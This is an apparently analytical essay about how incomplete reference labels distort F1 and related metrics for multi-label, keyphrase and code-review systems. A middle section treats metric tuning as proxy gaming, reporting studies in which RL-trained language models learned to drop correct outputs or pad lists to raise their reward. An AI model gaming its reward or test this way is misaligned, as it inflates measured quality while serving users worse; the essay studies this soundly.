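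Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues measure this preference more directly. Alongside their expert-labelled test, they follow review tools on public GitHub projects and count a suggestion as useful if the developer then changes the code to address it. Valid suggestions that developers ignore count as errors, so these labels are incomplete too, but they reflect what developers act on. Experts judged 150 of the tools' comments and found that only 60.7% identified a real issue, so a tool that leaves out the weakest comments could save developers a lot of reading.

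The ranking of tools depends heavily on how much weight precision is given. Among 11 tools, CodeRabbit, with 55% precision and 50% recall, ranks first if recall counts twice as much as precision (β = 2) and eighth if it counts half as much (β = 0.5). Greptile, with 73% precision and 37% recall, rises from seventh to second with the same change. Random omission of reference labels has the same effect on an F1 ranking as lowering β, so it can favour a tool like Greptile.

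The Claude agent's lead in AACR-Bench is much more secure if a team gives more weight to precision. With β = 0.5, the agent scores about 25, compared with 13 for GLM-4.7 and 10 for Claude without context. Randomly missing labels can't reverse this order. The labelled share must be at least about 40%, because 39.9% of the agent's comments matched the reference set. Even at that limit, the agent would score 36 and GLM-4.7 28.

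## Why does this count as proxy gaming?

Developers use F1 to choose between systems, tune thresholds and train models. If the reference set is incomplete, all three uses can favour output that scores higher but is less useful. This is *proxy gaming*, which means raising a measure that stands in for a goal without serving the goal. Researchers have directly measured the effect on the choice between systems. There is less evidence for training, and only a mathematical argument for thresholds.

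### The goal, the proxy and a formal test

The goal is useful and complete output, such as most of the phrases a buyer might type to find the camping kettle and few that no buyer would. Measuring this takes a complete reference set, so developers use observed F1 as a proxy. (True F1 is a proxy too, though a closer one, because it treats every correct label as equally useful.)

The term comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021), which says that "optimizers and adversaries" can game proxies. One of its examples is the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Another is a program that earned a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Unlike the cobra breeders, who knew they were cheating, the program had only learned what raised its score.

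Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. Call the proxy J1 and the true objective J2, and let π and π′ be two policies, meaning two ways the system could behave. The two measures are *hackable* if some pair of available policies satisfies

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

Proxy gaming occurs when switching from one system to another raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. At a labelled share of 0.2, switching from System B to System A raises observed F1, the proxy, from 0.167 to 0.18 and lowers true F1, the objective, from 0.50 to 0.30. Deleting a single phrase can have the same effect. If a system outputs "camping kettle" and "blue kettle", and "blue kettle" is correct but missing from the reference labels, dropping it raises observed F1 but lowers true F1 from 0.57 to 0.33.

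Skalse and colleagues give an example that also involves omitted items. A robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although it achieves half as much. If the reward counts two of the three rooms, the problem disappears, because the one missing room is never worth more than a room on the list. The kettle's record doesn't meet this condition, because it omits three phrases and lists only two. F1 also adds a penalty that the robot's reward lacks, since a system loses precision when it outputs an unlisted phrase.

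Hackability is an easy condition to meet, though. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can follow any policy, including random mixtures, practically every imperfect proxy is hackable. The exceptions are trivial, such as a measure that gives every policy the same score. A leaderboard, however, compares a finite set of systems, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem that finite sets nearly always allow some useful proxy that isn't hackable. Observed F1 isn't necessarily such a proxy. DocuNet and ATLOP already meet the definition because they swapped places when Huang and colleagues rescored them, but the swap was by less than a point, which hardly anyone would worry about.

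*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that gives more weight to the damage. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some base policy. It is then hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under this test, the result depends on which system the developers started with. If they tuned B into A, true F1 fell by 0.20. If they started with a system that had 10 correct outputs out of 20, its true F1 was 0.17, so A is an improvement and does not count as hacking.

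### Choosing a system or a threshold

*When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026) provides the best evidence that choosing by observed F1 can go wrong. Sun had GPT-5.2 extract facts from 998 DocRED passages in eight ways, then scored the same outputs against both the original labels and the fuller Re-DocRED labels.

| Method | F1 on DocRED | Rank | F1 on Re-DocRED | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 0.329 | 1 | 0.272 | 5 |
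| Single pass, no revision | 0.298 | 4 | 0.286 | 3 |
| Revision guided by logical rules | 0.294 | 5 | 0.296 | 1 |

In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and revises it. In the rule-guided method, a program flags gaps, such as a marriage that the model recorded in only one direction. Self-Refine scored 0.031 higher than the single pass on the old DocRED labels but 0.013 lower on the fuller ones, so a developer who chose by DocRED score would have picked Self-Refine.

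Self-Refine's revisions deleted facts. Only 14% of the deleted facts were true according to the old labels, but 31% were true according to the fuller ones. The revisions raised F1 by 0.027 on the old labels and lowered it by 0.017 on the fuller ones, which implies that the first drafts scored about 0.30 and 0.29. Half of either F1 is about 15%, so by the rule for extra outputs the deletions should raise F1 on the old labels and lower it on the fuller ones, as happened. (The 14% is so close to the threshold that other edits must have contributed to the gain.)

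This is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two versions of KD-DocRE, where one of the four scores was an estimate. It shows that a developer choosing by the scores would have picked a worse system because of missing labels, but not that any developer has done so.

The proof that tuning a threshold on incomplete labels can only make a system sparser assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated and that labels are missing at random. But real models are imperfectly calibrated, and real omissions are selective. None of the studies covered here tuned a real model's threshold on incomplete labels and then checked the result on fuller ones.

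### Training on F1

Sun also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that gave F1 against the DocRED labels a weight of 0.7. The rest of the reward was for logical consistency and correct formatting. The training method, GRPO, samples several outputs for each passage, scores them, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

Training raised F1 by 0.025 on DocRED, but on the fuller labels F1 fell by 0.005, which could easily be chance. About 20% of the predictions the model stopped making were true facts missing from DocRED. Sun repeated the training on DWIE, a dataset with nearly complete labels. There, the model made only 1.7% fewer predictions, and precision and recall both rose.

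This is the clearest case of training on an F1 reward removing correct output because labels were missing. It shows that the measured gain was illusory, but it doesn't show that training made the model worse. The reward also included consistency, and DWIE differs from DocRED in more than how complete its labels are.

An older experiment suggests that F1 rewards can shorten output. In *Neural Keyphrase Generation via Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rewards*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained models to write keyphrases for scientific articles. Existing models wrote too few. One averaged 4.3 per article, while the reference lists averaged 5.3. Chan, Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward that equals recall while the output is shorter than the reference list and F1 once it is at least as long, so wrong phrases do not lower the reward until the output reaches that length.

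The reward mainly increased the output of keyphrases that don't appear in the article's text, which are harder to produce. One model's output of these rose from 0.66 to 1.57 per article, compared with 2.43 in the reference lists. Its output of keyphrases that do appear in the text barely changed.

For comparison, the paper also trains the model on plain F1. For phrases that appear in the text, plain F1 rose from 0.367 to 0.378, but F1 on the first five outputs fell from 0.291 to 0.278. The second score pads short lists with wrong answers, so its fall means the model matched fewer reference phrases. F1 can rise with fewer matches only if the model also outputs fewer phrases. If these averages behave like pooled totals, the model wrote about 13% fewer phrases. The paper gives no counts for this version, and nobody checked whether the dropped phrases were valid. For phrases outside the text,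 both scores rose.

Chan and colleagues' reward penalizes unrecorded phrases only once the output is longer than the recorded list. If two phrases are recorded for the kettle, predicting only one of them, "camping kettle", gives a reward of 0.50. Adding the unrecorded "blue kettle" leaves the reward at 0.50, whereas plain F1 would fall. Adding a third phrase that is correct but unrecorded lowers the reward to 0.40.

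An F1 reward encourages a model to withhold correct answers if the model can predict well enough which answers are listed in the reference labels. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset, have more than one valid answer, though the dataset lists only one. Suppose a question has two valid answers. Giving both scores an F1 of 0.67. Giving one scores 1 if it is the listed answer and 0 otherwise, so a model that can't tell which is listed averages 0.50 and does better to give both. Withholding an answer raises the expected F1 only if the model can guess the listed one more than two-thirds of the time. *A²Search* avoids some of this problem by adding extra answers for 19% of its training questions to the reference set before training on F1.

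### When F1 makes output too long

F1 rewards can also lengthen output. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos without a fixed list of labels. Their F1 reward uses emotion wheels, charts that group related feelings, to merge synonyms. "Happy", "joyful" and "cheerful" might count as one output, so extra synonyms don't lower the score, and another word might match the reference. The model learned to write long, repetitive lists, which Lian and colleagues call reward hacking.

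They tried three penalties for writing more words than the reference list contains. The strictest multiplies the reward by

1 / (outputs − reference labels + 1).

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. The score fell from 68.39 without a penalty to between 67.44 and 68.05 with one. Lian and colleagues advise against the strictest penalty because it degraded the reward during training.

These penalties rely on the reference list being about as long as it should be. If the list is too short, they reduce the reward for correct output a second time. Suppose someone used them to train a system for the camping kettle, with only two of its five correct phrases in the reference list. Outputting all five phrases would exceed the reference count by three, so the strictest penalty would leave 1/(5 − 2 + 1), or a quarter, of the reward.

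| Output | F1 alone | With strictest penalty | With reference labels / outputs | With log(reference labels) / log(outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "camping kettle" only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All five correct phrases | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The logarithmic penalty is usually the mildest, but when only one label is on record, any output with more than one label scores zero because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Most eBay listings with clicks have a single recorded phrase, so this penalty would be a bad choice for them.

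In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) also found that a model trained on F1 could output too much. Its task was to extract events and their "arguments", the people, places and things involved in them. When they rewarded F1 and correct formatting, the most common error was excess output. They tried adding several other rewards, including a penalty for exceeding the reference count. Every combination reduced the number of extra arguments, by 2,086 to 3,917, but increased the number of missing ones, by 430 to 2,422. They counted both kinds of error against the reference labels, so some of the removed arguments may have been correct.

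Other researchers have designed rewards that penalize extra output less. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to find objects in crowded images, where it tends to report too few. The reward subtracts 1 for each missed object and a smaller amount, α, for each false one. An extra object is worth reporting if its chance of being in the reference set is above α/(1 + α). Unlike the threshold for F1, this one doesn't depend on the other outputs, but missing labels still affect which objects are worth reporting. With α at 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. If half the labels are missing at random, an object is worth reporting only if the chance that it's really in the image is above 0.4.

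*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to spot design flaws in user interfaces and leaves uncertain labels out of the reward. The researchers planted flaws and calculated F1 only on those and on design principles that an earlier check had found clean. Flaws that were already there are excluded, so reporting one doesn't lower F1 unless the earlier check missed it.

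### A score designed not to reward withholding

*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise signals such as hesitation or stress in short clips of conversation. Ravi, Bargum and colleagues argue that a system scored with ordinary F1 learns to leave out a label when it might be slightly wrong. To test this, they started with perfect output, took half of the labels that had suitable substitutes, and either deleted them or replaced them with closely related signals. Deletion gave an F1 of 0.825, while replacement gave 0.743.

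The paper's own score, evidence-weighted F1, gives partial credit for related signals. It also weights a reference label more heavily if more raters marked the signal or if they marked it with more confidence. Adding a prediction that matches an unclaimed reference label raises the score exactly when the prediction's credit is more than half of the current score. An exact match has a credit of 1, so including it always raises the score, however weak the evidence for it.

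Whether a system gains by withholding a correct, low-weight label depends on how the score counts outputs. Suppose a clip's reference set has stress with a weight of 0.90 and hesitation with a weight of 0.25. If each output added 1 to the denominator, predicting both would score 0.73 and predicting only stress would score 0.84. A system would then gain by withholding hesitation. In evidence-weighted F1, a matched output adds only the weight of its reference label, so predicting both scores 1 and predicting only stress scores 0.88.

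The protection covers labels with weak support but not missing labels. If a third signal is present in the clip but no rater marked it, predicting it lowers the score from 1 to 0.70. Missing labels are likely because the raters were told that a false positive is worse than a missing label.

### Does gaming require intent?

One could object that this is just measurement error, since the score is wrong because the reference set has gaps, and nobody tried to exploit it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives this objection some support, because it has a separate category for outcomes that neither the person who set the proxy nor the system optimising it intended. Its example is platforms that maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and ended up addicting many users. A team that sincerely tunes for F1 and ends up with a sparse system looks rather similar.

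But the boat-racing program didn't intend to cheat either, and the same paper counts it as gaming. Skalse and colleagues define optimising as any search process that tends to move towards a higher proxy score. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but the search favours the same outputs whether or not anyone intends it to.

If a team only reports B's score, missing labels make the score too low but don't change B. Optimising for observed F1 can make B itself worse. Suppose the team removes a batch of outputs whenever that raises observed F1. Dropping 40 of B's 80 less certain outputs raises observed F1 from 0.167 to 0.170, and dropping the other 40 raises it to 0.180. Meanwhile, true F1 falls from 0.50 to 0.425 and then to 0.30. Each step looks like progress, but together they remove 32 correct labels.

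The error can also grow as the system learns which labels tend to be recorded, which KD-DocRE probably did. Suppose a team had measured once what share of the true relations DocRED labels, then corrected every later score as if the missing labels were random. It would still have overrated KD-DocRE.

The objection holds when nobody acts on the score, and for systems that became sparse for some other reason. GROOV learned to reproduce label lists, not to raise F1, so even if missing labels inflated its score on AmazonCat, that would be a scoring error until somebody chose GROOV because of it. If a team wants few comments because its programmers have little time, as the instructions for the Claude agent in AACR-Bench suggest, short output may be the team's actual goal.

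## Does fixing the number of outputs solve the problem?

Fixing the number of outputs solves part of the problem. If a system's score is the number of hits in its first k outputs, always divided by k, it can't raise that score by outputting fewer labels. Labels missing from the reference at random also don't change which system has the higher expected score. Selective omissions from the reference can still change the ranking, though, and the score doesn't penalize a system for filling spare places among the k with wrong outputs.

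### Scoring rules on one input

Suppose buyers had left three phrases for the camping kettle instead of two. One system outputs a single phrase, which is one of the three. Another outputs five phrases, and the first and fourth are among the three.

| Scoring rule | One output, one hit | Five outputs, two hits |
|---|---|---|
| Precision over actual outputs | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| F1@M | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1@O | 0.50 | 0.33 |
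| F1@5, padded | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Precision over k = 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B@5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

F1@M is ordinary F1 computed on all M of the system's outputs. F1@O uses only the first O outputs, here three. Yuan and colleagues defined both because they thought it wrong to compare a fixed number of outputs with reference lists of very different lengths.

The older F1@5 uses the first five outputs. When there are fewer than five, Yuan and colleagues calculate precision by dividing hits by the actual number of outputs, so a system that stops early gets the same score as under F1@M. Chan and colleagues padded short lists to five with random wrong answers so that the two scores would differ. The padded score is 2 · hits/(5 + number of reference labels), however early the system stops.

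F1@O sets only a maximum number of outputs. The first system in the table stopped after one phrase, so its precision is 1/1. Zhang and colleagues describe the precision part of F1@O as identical to R-precision, a measure from document search, but this holds only for systems that produce at least O outputs. According to the NIST-hosted documentation for trec_eval, the usual scoring program for TREC, R-precision counts any places a system leaves empty as wrong answers. The one-phrase system would therefore have an R-precision of 1/3.

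Another weakness of F1@O is that it can misrank systems even when they output the same number of labels. Its cut-off is the number of reference labels, so the cut-off shrinks when labels are missing. Suppose the kettle has five valid phrases and two systems output five phrases each. The first system outputs a valid phrase followed by four wrong ones, and the second outputs a wrong phrase followed by four valid ones. On a complete list, the first system scores 0.20 and the second scores 0.80. If buyers record just one of the five valid phrases, chosen at random, the cut-off falls to one and only each system's first phrase counts. The first system then scores 0.20 on average, and the second always scores zero.

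### Is B@k new?

B@k is the usual precision at k under another name. Zhang and colleagues present it as a new metric and argue that precision at k favours sparse systems because it divides their hits by a smaller number. Their argument holds for the version common in keyphrase research, but not for the versions used in extreme classification (choosing from a very large set of labels) or document search.

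*The Extreme Classification Repository* (Bhatia, Dahiya and colleagues, 2016), a collection of datasets and benchmark results, defines precision at k as the number of reference labels among the k highest-scoring labels, divided by k. The classifiers it compares score every label, so they can always return k labels. When a system returns fewer than k documents, the trec_eval program also divides by k and counts the missing documents as non-relevant.

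By default, however, trec_eval skips any query for which a system returns nothing. A system could therefore raise its average by returning nothing for difficult queries. The documentation warns about this, and its example of official TREC usage includes an option that scores such queries as zero.

Zhang and colleagues compare B@k with precision over actual outputs on the eBay data, but some of their precision figures can't be right. Precision divides the same hits by a smaller number, so it can't be lower than B@k, yet One2Seq has a precision of 24.6% and a B@3 of 25.5% at k = 3. PUSL's figures at k = 6 have the same problem. Recalculating precision from B@k and the output counts is safer. When the systems are asked for six phrases on eBay listings with few recorded phrases, GROOV leads PUSL by about 55% to 35% on precision over actual outputs, but PUSL leads by 19.5% to 9.4% on B@6.

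### Why a fixed count keeps the order

Suppose a test has N inputs and gives every system k places per input. If a system has t correct outputs in those places, its true B@k is t/(kN). Under random omission, each correct output has the same chance, c, of being in the reference set. The expected number of hits is therefore ct, and

expected observed B@k = ct/(kN) = c · true B@k.

Every system's expected score shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. This holds even if some systems leave places empty, because every system's score is still divided by kN.

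This result is a special case of a theorem by Jain, Prabhu and Varma in *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions for Recommendation, Tagging, Ranking* (2016). They show that dividing each hit by the chance that its label was recorded gives a score that equals true precision at k on average, even when the chances differ between labels and inputs. If every chance is c, this just divides all the scores by c.

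In the earlier example, systems A and B produce 18 and 50 correct outputs. If the test has 20 inputs with five places each, the fraction of places filled correctly is 0.18 for A and 0.50 for B on complete labels. At a labelled share of 0.05, these scores fall to 0.009 and 0.025, so B still leads, whereas F1 puts A ahead by 0.072 to 0.048.

These are expected scores, so chance can still affect the comparison when few labels are left. At c = 0.05, only five reference labels remain. B's correct outputs include all of A's, so B can't score lower than A, but the two tie about 14% of the time, when none of the five labels is among the 32 that only B found. When each system finds correct outputs that the other misses, chance can also reverse their ranking, as happened when Buckley and Voorhees removed search judgements at random.

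The proof also applies to padded F1 if the scorer pools the totals, since the denominator is again the same for every system, but it doesn't apply to padded F1 averaged per input. With k = 5 and complete reference lists, a hit adds 2/10 to the score of an input with five correct labels and 2/50 to that of an input with 45, a ratio of 5. If the lists contain only a fifth of the correct labels, a hit adds 2/6 and 2/14, and the ratio falls to 2.3. A system that leads because of its hits on inputs with few correct labels could then lose its lead.

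If a system gives k or fewer outputs, deleting one can never raise its B@k score, no matter how labels go missing. The score falls if the deleted output was a hit and otherwise stays the same. A system therefore gains nothing by withholding "blue kettle", even if buyers' clicks systematically omit such phrases.

### How selective omission can still change the order

Selective omission can change the order because it multiplies different systems' hits by different amounts. Suppose again that a test has 50 correct labels for popular items and 50 for obscure ones, with 60% of the first group and 20% of the second on record. Systems D and E each fill all 100 places:

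| System | Correct, popular items | Correct, obscure items | True score | Expected observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| E | 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

D wins although it found far fewer correct labels, because more of its correct labels were in the reference set. This also happens with real systems. The two knowledge-graph systems that swapped places when Zhou and colleagues added missing facts had both been scored on their top ten answers.

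*Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020), a study of recommender systems, considers random omission unlikely in practice because people don't choose what to watch or rate by relevance alone.

Rare labels tend to be missing from the reference more often than common ones, so a system that predicts only common labels will often look better than it is.

Bhatia and colleagues warn of a cruder version, in which a system gets a high precision at k by predicting the most common labels for every input. They recommend also reporting a score that gives more weight to labels with a low estimated chance of being recorded. The two scores can rank systems differently. On a task of predicting related Wikipedia articles from a title, a classifier called PfastreXML came last of 14 on ordinary precision at 5 but ninth on the weighted version. The weighted ranking isn't necessarily better,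 because the weights are estimates and Jain, Prabhu and Varma introduced both the weighted score and PfastreXML.

### What happens to GROOV's win?

GROOV's lead on Amazon products with few labels disappears when B@k replaces F1@O. At k = 5 it is level with One2One and PUSL, and at k = 10 it comes last. The table gives the average number of outputs and hits per product.

| System | Outputs, k = 5 | Hits | B@5 | Outputs, k = 10 | Hits | B@10 |
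|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROOV | 2.97 | 2.42 | 48.33 | 2.99 | 2.43 | 24.34 |
| One2One | 5 | 2.42 | 48.37 | 10 | 3.86 | 38.58 |
| PUSL | 4.91 | 2.38 | 47.67 | 9.49 | 3.87 | 38.71 |
| One2Seq | 4.71 | 1.94 | 38.74 | 8.83 | 3.06 | 30.63 |

GROOV's output barely changed between the two tests. At k = 10, its three outputs could score at most 29.9, even if all of them were hits. The result therefore depends largely on the choice of k. At k = 3, GROOV would probably lead, because PUSL needed nearly five outputs to find as many labels.

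Zhang and colleagues consider B@10 the more balanced measure because it reveals GROOV's limitations. That's reasonable if someone needs ten labels per product. But a low B@10 doesn't show that missing labels inflated GROOV's F1, because GROOV would also score low if the reference lists were complete and it found fewer of the labels on them.

None of these products has more than ten reference labels, so B@10 is recall on a different scale. The products average 5.5 reference labels, of which PUSL found 70% and GROOV 44%. Multiplying these recalls by 0.55 gives the models' B@10 scores.

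On the other five test sets, a long output didn't always score well. For EU laws with many labels, GROOV wrote about 17 labels when asked for 30 and had a B@30 of 41.4, while One2One wrote all 30 and scored 16.6. GROOV came last at both values of k on the remaining four sets.

If possible, a developer should choose k based on how the predictions will be used. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2023) point out that many problems call for exactly k predictions. For example, a web page may have room for five suggestions. Zhang and colleagues also mention the constraints of a website, but in their tests they set k to the average number of recorded labels and to twice that. On eBay, this gives three and six, although sellers expect 20 to 30 phrases. Setting k from an incomplete list makes the score depend on the missing labels again. If the use doesn't suggest a number, it would be better to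 report B@k for several values, so that readers can see where the ranking changes.

### Low ceilings

Even a perfect system gets a low B@k on an input with few reference labels. With r reference labels, the highest possible score is min(r, k)/k, so a system can score at most 0.20 at k = 5 on a product with one reference label.

One of the Amazon datasets in Bhatia and colleagues' collection averages 2.29 labels per product, which limits precision at 5 to about 46%. The best system listed scores 22%, which is nearly half of that maximum and so better than it looks.

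Padded F1 also has a maximum below 1. Yuan and colleagues calculate that a perfect system would get an F1 of 0.858 at k = 5 and 0.626 at k = 10 on KP20k, a set of scientific articles with an average of 5.3 keyphrases each. The drop makes sense only if the system must output ten phrases at k = 10. But the formula in their paper lets a perfect system stop when it runs out of correct phrases, so its score would not fall as k rose.

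Low ceilings don't affect the ranking of systems on the same inputs, but they make scores on different inputs hard to compare. On AmazonCat, PUSL's B@10 is 69.2 for products with many labels and 38.7 for products with few. The ceilings for these groups are 100 and 55, so PUSL reaches about 70% of the ceiling in both. Zhang and colleagues take the generally higher scores on inputs with many labels as a sign that those inputs are better annotated, but the difference in PUSL's AmazonCat scores is not evidence of that.

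Padding can also penalise a system for giving a short list when a short list is correct. Martínez-Cruz, López-López and Portela (2023), in *ChatGPT vs State-of-the-Art Models*, compared ChatGPT with KeyBART, a model built to write keyphrases. For keyphrases that appear in the text of KP20k articles, KeyBART led by 0.398 to 0.251 on F1@M but only by 0.301 to 0.232 on padded F1@5. The narrower gap suggests that KeyBART wrote shorter lists. By their count, though, these articles average only 2.34 such keyphrases, so a short list may have been correct.

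KeyBART also fell from first of ten models to fifth, while Prompt Base KPG rose from eighth to first. These changes in rank are less trustworthy because Martínez-Cruz and colleagues probably copied several of the other models' scores, which match those in Chan and colleagues' paper to the third decimal. If some of the copied F1@5 scores came from papers that didn't pad short lists, the ranking compares scores calculated under two different rules.

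### Filling the places with junk

Because B@k never penalises wrong outputs within the first k, a system has no reason to leave a place empty. "Camping kettle" alone gets a B@5 of 0.20, and so does "camping kettle" followed by four phrases about garden furniture. Padded F1@5 also gives these two outputs the same score. A developer who tunes for either score should make the system fill every place, since any guess might be a hit. Developers can therefore add useless phrases without lowering the score, which is proxy gaming in the opposite direction from F1, where they can gain by removing correct phrases.

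Systems that have to fill a quota produce poor phrases. For a listing of the video games *Shenmue I & II*, One2One suggested some good phrases but also "shenmue iii ps4", which refers to a different game. Zhang and colleagues also blame the quota for the poor ratings that human judges gave One2One on popular listings with few recorded phrases.

B@k doesn't reflect this problem. On eBay listings with few recorded phrases, One2One has the highest B@6, with 24.5 against PUSL's 19.5. It found 1.47 recorded phrases per listing with six outputs, and PUSL found 1.17 with about 3.3 outputs. One2One's longer lists may well be more useful to a seller who wants many suggestions, but they would get the same B@6 if every phrase outside the reference set were nonsense.

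The extra training that made PUSL write more phrases lowered F1@O on these listings but raised B@6 from 19.5 to 21.0. The average listing gained about one phrase and 0.09 hits, or roughly ten unrecorded phrases for every recorded one. The training improved PUSL if most of the unrecorded phrases are valid, and probably made it worse if most are junk. Neither score can distinguish these cases, because both count a valid unrecorded phrase as a miss, just like a useless one. F1@O can penalise these misses, while B@6 does not.

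## What do measures of label-universe coverage add?

Researchers use "coverage" for two different measures, and both add information that counting hits doesn't provide. The *universe membership rate* is the share of a system's outputs that people use as labels somewhere in the domain, so it counts such phrases even when a listing's own record leaves them out. *Label breadth* is the number of different labels a system predicts correctly at least once, so it exposes systems that keep repeating a few common labels. Neither can replace a complete reference set, because membership doesn't depend on whether a label fits the input, and breadth counts only labels that somebody recorded.

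### Do people use these labels?

The label universe is the full collection of labels known to be in use, whatever input they belong to. The first measure is then

universe membership rate = outputs found in the label universe / all outputs.

Suppose a system suggests "camping kettle", "blue kettle", "campfire kettle" and "kettle blue for camp" for the camping kettle. Only the first is on the listing's record, so precision is 25%. If buyers have typed the first three while looking for any product on the site, the membership rate is 75%.

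Pooling the records of many listings fills a lot of gaps. If "blue kettle" fits 50 listings and each record has an independent 90% chance of omitting it, the chance that all 50 omit it is only 0.5%. Pooling doesn't help with a phrase that fits only one listing, or with the name of a product so new that nobody has searched for it.

Zhang and colleagues requested five phrases per eBay listing from both PUSL and One2One and checked which ones appeared in a list of about a million phrases that buyers had typed. A phrase missing from the list may be too rare to be worth suggesting to a seller. The last two columns of the table give estimates of how many phrases per eBay listing from each system were on the buyers' list. These estimates again assume about three distinct phrases from PUSL and five from One2One.

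| Group of listings | PUSL, membership | One2One, membership | PUSL, listed phrases | One2One, listed phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few interactions, few phrases | 75.6% | 61.4% | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Popular, few phrases | 80.1% | 61.2% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Popular, many phrases | 93.9% | 90.4% | 3.1 | 4.5 |

PUSL has the higher rate in every group, but One2One supplies more phrases that buyers use. Dividing both totals by the five phrases requested would put One2One ahead by 61% to 45% on rarely visited listings. One2One had to supply two more phrases than PUSL, probably its weakest guesses, so comparing the first three phrases from each would be fairer.

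The membership rate therefore does not by itself discourage sparse output. A system that outputs only "camping kettle" for every listing on the site still scores 100%. Dividing by a fixed output count removes the reward for withholding phrases, but a system could still fill every place with popular phrases unrelated to the item.

The measure helps most with phrases that fit an item but that nobody types. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four short advertising keywords per listing. People judged all of its phrases relevant, but only 16% were in the universe, compared with 72% of PUSL's. A test of relevance alone would not have shown this difference. The comparison favours PUSL, which had trained on buyers' search phrases for 422,617 listings, while GPT-4 was given no examples. The paper doesn't report how many listings these two figures cover.

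### Requiring relevance as well

To catch popular but unrelated phrases, Zhang and colleagues combine the two tests:

combined relevance score = outputs that GPT-4 accepts and that are in the universe / all outputs.

| Group of listings | PUSL | One2One |
|---|---|---|
| Few interactions, few phrases | 72.3% | 57.8% |
| Popular, few phrases | 76.5% | 57.8% |
| Popular, many phrases | 85.9% | 84.0% |

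These scores are only 3 to 8 points below the membership rates because GPT-4 accepted more than 90% of the phrases in the universe. It also accepted more than 80% of those outside it, so nearly all of PUSL's lead in the first two groups comes from its higher membership rates. The combined score is still a share of the phrases a system outputs, so a system that output one safe phrase per listing would score 100%.

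A human judge's verdict can also conflict with the list of searches. The judge rejected "thumb grip" for a set of joystick caps although the phrase was in the universe. That doesn't prove the judge wrong, because buyers who searched for "thumb grip" may have wanted the camera accessory of the same name. Searches that led to clicks on joystick caps would be better evidence. Requiring a phrase to pass both tests doesn't resolve such a disagreement, since failing either one counts as an error.

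### How many different labels does a system get right?

In their 2022 paper on missing labels, Schultheis and colleagues recommend a measure of the variety of a system's correct output:

label breadth = labels predicted correctly at least once / all labels.

Suppose the label universe has five labels and the test has three kettle listings. Each listing has "kettle" on record, plus one of "camping kettle", "electric kettle" and "whistling kettle". The fifth label, "copper kettle", fits none of the listings. Two systems each output one phrase per listing.

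| Outputs for the three listings | Precision | Membership rate | Label breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kettle", "kettle", "kettle" | 100% | 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| "camping kettle", "electric kettle", "copper kettle" | 67% | 100% | 2/5 = 40% |

The first system is always right but gives every seller the same suggestion. The second makes a mistake but gets twice as many different labels right.

Schultheis, Kotłowski and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized test utilities for long-tail performance in extreme multi-label classification*, show that precision can barely change when a classifier loses most of its labels. They trained one classifier on all of AmazonCat's roughly 13,000 labels and another on only the 1,000 most common. With three outputs per product, precision fell from 78.5% to 76.4%, but breadth, the share of all labels predicted correctly at least once, fell from 40.5% to 7.4%. The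 second classifier could reach a breadth of only about 7.5% with 1,000 labels, so it had predicted nearly all of them correctly at least once.

Per-label F1 can reveal the same weakness. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that always chose "earn", the label for company earnings, as its first answer on Reuters news stories. Its pooled F1 was 41.6 and its per-label F1 only 10.9. Testing each label separately raised the per-label score to 38.2 and left the pooled score almost unchanged.

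Some measures called coverage don't require the outputs to be correct. *DRAGON* (2026), which classifies software repositories, divides the number of different labels a system outputs by the number of different labels in the reference set. The mistaken "copper kettle" would then count as much as a correct phrase, and a system could reach 100% by assigning each label to one repository at random. Zhang and colleagues found that PUSL generates 30% more unique labels per item. This figure counts different phrases on the same listing, so a system could do well without breadth by giving every listing the same varied set.

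### Why rare labels count for more

Only the first correct prediction of a label adds to breadth. If a system outputs a label for several inputs, with probabilities s1, s2 and so on of being right, its chance of getting the label right at least once is

1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2)…

Suppose a system has output "kettle" once, with a 0.9 probability of being correct. Outputting it for a second listing with the same probability adds only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the expected number of distinct labels the system gets right at least once. Outputting "enamel kettle" instead, which it has never output, adds 0.10 even with only a 0.1 probability of being correct. The second "kettle" would contribute nine times as much to precision as "enamel kettle".

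In the 2023 paper, the researchers trained one model on AmazonCat and then chose its three outputs per product in different ways, each meant to maximise a different score.

| Score to maximise | Precision | Label breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 83.4% | 33.1% |
| Per-label F1 | 70.6% | 77.8% |
| Label breadth | 4.3% | 82.7% |

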